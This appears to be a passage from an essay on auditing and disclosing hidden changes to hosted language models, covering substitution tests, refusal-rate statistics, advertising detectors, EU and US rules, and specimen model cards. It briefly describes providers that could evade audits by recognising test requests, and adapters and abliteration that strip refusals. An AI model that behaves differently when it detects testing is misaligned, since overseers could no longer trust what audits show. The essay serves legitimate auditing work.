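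Gao and colleagues tested for changes with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers to each. The test's median power, the share of real changes it detects, was 77% for changes such as storing the weights less precisely. It also detected full fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were about programming. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

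### Getting more from each request

Some services also return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. They repeated this ten times, because other customers' requests can slightly alter the numbers, and calculated

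S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, the method based on output probabilities had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and cost about a thousandth as much. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities.

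For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by δ, it picks the leading one of the pair with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a small change to the model moves their scores apart by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.5%, but at 0.01 it rises to 88%. An auditor can find such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer.

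Five of these prompts, sent three times each, gave an AUC of 0.90 on a similar benchmark, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of full fine-tuning. The researchers found at least one usable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched.

### Small adapters and honest differences

Small adapters are harder to detect. The 2025 benchmark included rank-8 LoRAs trained on up to 512 examples, and every method that Chauvin and colleagues compared had difficulty detecting them. After 256 training steps on a small Qwen model, LoRA had changed the weights about 250 times less than full fine-tuning had. The researchers attribute this difference to the limited number of directions in which LoRA can change a matrix. The learning rate probably contributed too, because both methods used the same very low one, and developers normally train LoRA at a higher rate.

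These adapters were trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, so they may have barely changed the models' behaviour. An adapter that doubles a model's refusals must change many of its answers, which should make it easier to detect, at least on the requests it affects.

A test sensitive enough to detect a small adapter may also react to harmless differences. Providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, often without publishing them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues raised the thresholds of several tests until a range of such legitimate settings would rarely trigger them. With these thresholds and 200 requests, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues never detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with a different model. A second test also never detected it. *DiFR* (2025) describes that test as ranking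 each answer against about 100 from a trusted copy of the model.

Mei and colleagues' method measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It fits one temperature to the whole batch, which corrects for much of the effect of a provider's settings, and then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising. On 26 ordinary services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older version of the advertised model, and the method never detected it.

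A service that added its own system prompt triggered this test in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An adapter might also trigger it, but the test is meant to detect a few odd answers among many normal ones. An adapter usually affects every answer, and fitting the temperature could hide part of that shift. A pass would therefore be weak evidence that no adapter is present.

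A change in reasoning effort can also be mistaken for a change of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and the same model with a different level of reasoning effort 61% of the time. It flagged a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could try to avoid detection by recognising test requests and treating them differently.

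### How many requests does a before-and-after test need?

A customer who knows that a model has changed still needs to test whether it refuses more. They can send a fixed set of requests before and after the change, with the same settings, and count the refusals. The set should include both harmful and harmless requests, because either kind alone can't separate a change in the model's threshold for refusing from a change in its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

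The number of requests needed depends on the size of the change. If p₁ is the refusal rate before the change and p₂ the rate after it, each version of the model needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. This gives the test 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power.

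| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | about 8,146 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,055 |
| 5% | 10% | about 431 |
| 5% | 25% | about 46 |

The last figure is rough, because 46 requests would produce only two or three refusals before the change. An exact calculation would give a somewhat larger number.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Using the same requests both times can reduce the number needed, because the customer can look only at requests whose outcome changed. If an adapter turns 3% of answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, about 260 requests are enough to detect the rise from 5% to 8%. The reduction is smaller if the model's refusals also vary at random from one attempt to the next.

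### Why the choice of topics matters more

Suppose an adapter raises refusals from 5% to 65% on questions about medicine doses and changes nothing else. If one request in 20 is about doses, the overall refusal rate rises from 5% to 8%, and an unpaired test needs about 1,055 requests per version to detect the change. A test containing only dose questions would need about a dozen per version. A test with no dose questions can't detect the change, however many requests it includes.

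A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the requests used to test it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models on four benchmarks, collecting 7.1 million answers. One model, Airavata, refused 50.0% of harmless requests on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, but only 1.6% on XSTest. Refusal rates also varied by subject within a benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless requests overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

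The table gives results for four models on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance rates was −0.03, so knowing one rate was almost no help in predicting the other. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be as low as about −0.46, which would be a moderate trade-off. The result also comes from comparing different models, and moving the refusal threshold within one model still reduces one error and increases the other.

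The choice of judge matters more for harmful compliance than for refusals. When two AI judges labelled the same answers, their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. An auditor who switches judges between the two rounds could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the model.

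Testing more topics makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 separate topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of topics fixes this, but each topic then needs more requests.

### Checking a service repeatedly

Repeated checks also accumulate false alarms. A customer who runs an ordinary test every month has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, on each new request, that the two versions will score differently for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The stake is multiplied by

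(1 + f(old score) − f(new score)) / exp(ε)

where f is a small neural network trained on the earlier results, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore keep testing and report a change whenever the stake reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues tested this on three models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 requests. It detected larger changes with fewer requests, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The researchers warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

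### Detecting advertising in answers

An advertising detector looks for promotional text in a single answer, so it needs no earlier answers for comparison. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from AI search engines, some with advertisements inserted by language models. They then changed the style of the advertisements, the models that wrote them, or both. The table shows the share of answers with advertisements that each detector found. The new style in the table mentions a product unobtrusively and gives practical reasons to buy it.

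| Detector | Familiar style and models | New style | New models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, classifies pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 70.9% | 87.1% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, classifies pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 65.1% | 89.7% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, looks at which words occur | 91.4% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 43.0% |
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Three of the four detectors were much less accurate on new advertisements, so a good score on familiar ones is weak evidence that a detector will work on new ones. ModernBERT did much better, perhaps because it learned to mark the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advertisement separately.

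But every advertisement in the test was extra text that promoted a named product. If the kettle shop's chatbot fails to mention that a rival kettle is quieter, there may be no promotional text to detect. Comparing recommendations over time would be more useful. If the share of answers recommending the shop's own brand rose from 40% to 60%, about 94 requests per version would be enough to detect the rise with 80% power.

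### Why answers don't reveal the cause

Suppose a chatbot starts refusing more questions about medicines. The operator may have added an adapter, rewritten the system prompt or moved to a new model version, and any of these can produce the same refusals. A stricter filter or a software fault could too.

In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues describe real cases of altered system prompts, software faults and replaced models. On three occasions in 2025, altered system prompts shaped Grok's answers to users on X, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a faulty update. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. In 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

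The pattern of changes is only weak evidence of what caused them. Differences across many unrelated subjects might suggest a new model, but adapters can also have broad side effects. An auditor could also ask the chatbot to ignore its instructions, since Maiya and colleagues found that trained personas usually survived this request better than prompted ones. However, some prompted behaviour also survives, and some adapters lose their effect.

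Without a trusted reference, an auditor cannot be sure that a model's behaviour has changed at all. One round of answers can show that a service refuses 8% of a set of requests, but not that it used to refuse 5%. If several providers of the same open model give different answers, comparing them does not reveal which provider altered the model. An operator can also give different customers different settings, so the auditor may not receive the same answers as other customers.

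Someone with access to the weights could investigate further, for instance with an introspection adapter, but an outsider has to ask the provider. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier changes, but two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. In the 2026 study, the researchers found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. They could directly confirm the cause of only one, the Mistral replacement, because Together AI had listed it in a public changelog.

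## What must be disclosed about a modified model, and by whom?

In most cases, no law requires anyone to disclose that an adapter has changed what a model refuses, emphasises or flags. EU law covers very large modifications and certain high-risk uses, California requires a summary of training data, and the US government sets conditions for the models it buys. Outside these cases, users depend on what the modifier chooses to publish, and descriptions of public adapters are often missing or wrong.

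### What each party knows

Suppose a company publishes an open model, and a hobbyist trains an adapter that makes it refuse less. The hobbyist merges the two and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A software firm finds the merged model there and builds a tutoring service on it. A student who uses the service deals with the firm, but only the hobbyist knows what the adapter was for.

| Party | Usually knows | May not know | Main duty in the EU |
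|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the original model | What others do to the model later | Document the model and summarise its training data |
| Modifier | The adapter's training data and purpose | Side effects it never tested for | Usually none for the model itself |
| Hosting platform | The files and the uploader's description | Whether the description is true | Handle reports of illegal content |
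| Operator | Its own prompts and filters | How someone changed a merged model | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI |
| User | The answers | Whether anyone changed the model | None |

If the tutoring firm trains the adapter itself, it is both modifier and operator, and has no excuse for not knowing what changed.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company or person that develops it and places it on the market under their own name. When someone uploads a model to a repository, the uploader, not the repository, is its provider. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that companies settle some of this uncertainty by contract.

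The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, though they aren't binding. It treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks posed by the most advanced models. As a rough test, it asks whether

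training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute for the original model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token. For a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is therefore about 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

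Training an adapter on 1,600 examples of 300 tokens each uses 480,000 tokens. By the same estimate, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one ten-millionth of the threshold. The real figure is lower because LoRA doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. To reach the threshold, the modifier would need to train on at least five trillion tokens.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The example adapter's compute is less than a millionth of the lower figure.

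Modifiers who cross the threshold must document only their modification and the data they used for it. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they do not have to supply the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The limit on documentation and the open-source exemption do not apply in the same way to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also notify the Commission and assess the risks.

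It is less clear who the modifier is when a customer trains an adapter through a developer's online service. The European Commission decides case by case and treats control over the weights as an important factor. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore remain responsible for a change its customer ordered.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

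### What a compute threshold misses

The amount of compute used in training doesn't show what the training changed. Cao and colleagues weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals with an adapter trained on only 1,600 harmless examples. Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found can take even less compute, because a modifier can edit it out of the weights without further training. A model that has lost most of its refusals this way would still be far below the compute threshold.

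The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider if the change significantly increased systemic risk. But a modifier who did the calculation would have little reason to expect to be treated as one. A change in emphasis, such as recommending one brand more often, would probably not meet the underlying test, because it needn't affect generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

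The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It expects more modifications to reach it as modifiers use more compute, and it may change its approach.

There are still good reasons to keep the compute threshold. A modifier can calculate the compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. A threshold based on behaviour would be much harder to apply because, as Al Hasan and Biswas found, results depend on the test requests and on who judges the answers. Two honest modifiers could therefore test the same adapter and disagree about whether the law applied to them.

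A provider's duties also suit large training runs better than small ones. A copyright policy for 1,600 examples that the modifier wrote would give the public very little information. Lowering the threshold to cover behavioural adapters would impose this paperwork on thousands of hobbyists without requiring them to report how often their models refuse.

A better rule would keep the threshold and add a much lighter duty for anyone who publishes a modified model or offers it to the public. They would have to state which model they started from, what they meant to change and what they tested. This duty would apply to adapters of any size, without making the people who make them full providers.

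### Duties that depend on how people use the system

Separate EU rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

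The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency adds an adapter that makes a screening tool flag twice as many applicants for rejection. If the tool's maker had not planned for the change and it affects the tool's accuracy or fairness, the agency could become the provider, however little compute it used.

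Under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, the original provider must then explain known limitations and failures to the new provider, give it targeted access for testing, and share enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of this applies yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so adding an adapter could bring an older system under them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's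 AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design chatbots so that people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, a duty that began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August.

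Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell users that a model has been modified. The kettle shop would have to make clear that its adviser is an AI, but not that an adapter makes it favour the shop's own brand. Mayer Brown notes that AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, so the shop may have to disclose this too if its adviser counts as an agent. General consumer law could require some further disclosure, because it bars EU traders from misleading customers by hiding commercial intent or leaving out important information.

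### Training data in California, model behaviour in Washington

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data before offering a system to Californians, and again before releasing a substantial modification. The law counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs. An adapter that doubles a public chatbot's refusals could plausibly qualify.

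The summary includes where the data came from, how many data points there are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. It must also explain how the data serve the system's intended purpose. The kettle shop might mention its brand there, but the law doesn't require it to report how often the chatbot recommends that brand, so a modifier could comply fully without measuring any change in behaviour.

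US federal procurement rules come closer to requiring disclosure of a model's behaviour. The July 2025 executive order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show how their model works by supplying its system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards.

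These rules apply only to government purchases, and they ban only deliberate partisan judgements. A vendor could still shift a model's politics by accident, as Graham and colleagues did with balanced economics answers, and would find out only by testing.

### Model cards, hashes and signatures

A model card is published with a model and describes its purpose, training, test results and limits. On Hugging Face, the card can name the original model and indicate whether the new one is an adapter, a full fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy. An adapter's configuration file can also record the original model's exact version, but after a merge the card may be the only record of the original model.

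A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a customer can use it to confirm that they have the same file the publisher tested. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the modifier's description is accurate. A signed adapter can still have an undisclosed effect, and finding it may require checking the weights, hidden states or answers. Merging or compressing a model produces a new file with a new hash, so a customer can't trace it to the old file unless the modifier records both hashes. For users of a hosted service, a hash is useful only if an auditor can check it.

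### Public adapters often fail basic checks

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports an audit of 80 randomly chosen public LoRA adapters. An adapter passed if its original model matched exactly, down to the version, and its update had an overall size, or norm, above 1, so that it was likely to have some effect. Only six (7.5%) passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had a mismatched original model. Because the sample was small, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%, which is still low.

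One programming adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had a norm of 0.02 and made practically no difference. Another adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues combined four adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, including the mismatched one, its GSM8K score fell by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points when they used only adapters that had passed the audit. A developer who trusted the listing would have blamed the method of combining adapters for a loss that came mostly from the mislabelled adapter.

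The checks are crude, because an adapter might still work on a slightly different version of its original model, and one that makes a small, precise change in behaviour could have a norm below 1. Aharon and colleagues also point out that harmful adapters can pass both checks. Even so, a platform could run the version check automatically at upload, which would catch many of the errors they found.

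### Undisclosed content in image adapters

The same problem is easier to see in image generators, where people use LoRA to teach a model a particular style, object or face. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that flagged 15.3% of 221,304 models and related files on the sharing site CivitAI as targeting real people. Platforms mostly rely on the uploader's description, tags and sample images to find such content, so an uploader can hide it by describing something else.

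Qiu and colleagues search for prompts that reveal what an adapter learned. To avoid generating thousands of images, they first look for prompts that line up with the strongest input directions in the adapter's weights. They then generate images for the best candidates, with and without the adapter, and look for results that are consistent and clearly different from the original model's.

A similar search of text adapters, like other ways of reading weights, would probably be better at finding a promoted brand name than a missing safety warning.

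### How a platform applies its own rules

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. Uploaders had tagged them "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated", which means that someone has edited a model's weights to remove its refusals.

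A model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for attacks, so the platform has to judge its purpose. In early October it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. A version from a different uploader, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed one and not the others, but it did not respond.

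Without an explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether the name was the reason. If it was, the rule encourages uploaders to disclose less, because someone could re-upload the same weights under a vaguer name. A platform that wants honest descriptions should judge a model by what it does and count an accurate description in the uploader's favour.

Automatic scans don't solve this problem. *Hugging Face*, a guide by the Australian regulator eSafety, notes that users can see the results of a malicious-code scan before they download a model. Such a scan can find a file that would attack the user's computer, but it can't tell whether a model will write ransomware on request.

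A model removed from one platform can reappear on another. When CivitAI banned models of real people, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. Platforms could share hashes of the files they have removed, which would catch exact copies but miss any file with even a tiny change.

### Objections to disclosure

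Companies worried about trade secrets can disclose what an adapter does without revealing how they trained it. A customer can learn that a chatbot favours the shop's brand without seeing the examples that taught it to. An adapter's training data can be valuable, and EU law protects trade secrets even when one provider has to help another comply. A company can keep its data and training settings confidential, or show them only to an auditor. It has a much weaker claim to keep the adapter's effect secret, because users need to know about it.

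Disclosure can also help people misuse a model. Stating on a model card that the model refuses fewer hacking questions makes it easier for attackers to find, and a precise account of what a moderation adapter misses would help spammers get past it. This is a good reason to withhold test prompts, exact thresholds and specific weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the general effect, at least for a model anyone can download. Attackers can test how often such a model refuses, whereas a firm looking for a safe tutoring model may not think to check unless the change is disclosed.

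Different readers should get different amounts of detail, because the most practical objection to disclosure is that few people will read it. Customers already click past privacy notices, and they would do the same with a page about ranks and hashes. A customer needs a sentence or two beside the chat, a developer choosing an adapter needs about ten lines, and an auditor needs the full test results.

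### A specimen disclosure

The kettle shop could publish a card like the one below, which uses invented figures for illustration. "Before" means the original model and "after" means the model with the adapter, both tested with the same prompts and settings.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Kettle Adviser 1.2, published by the shop on 1 December 2026, with a contact address for complaints |
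| Original model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the exact version and file hash |
| File | Rank-8 LoRA, not merged, with its hash and the shop's signature |
| Purpose | To recommend the shop's own brand first among products that suit the customer about equally well |
| Training data | 1,600 sample chats written by staff, with no customer data |
| Intended effect | Own brand recommended first in 40% of 200 test chats before, 60% after |
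| Direct questions | Quieter kettle correctly named in 99 of 100 chats before, 98 after |
| Refusals | Harmful requests: 96% before, 95% after. Harmless requests: 4% before, 5% after. 500 of each |
| Capability | No gain found on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, to within 3 points; other skills not tested |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, other versions of the model, use with other adapters |
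| Notice to customers | "You are chatting with an AI. When products suit you about equally well, it recommends our own brand first." |
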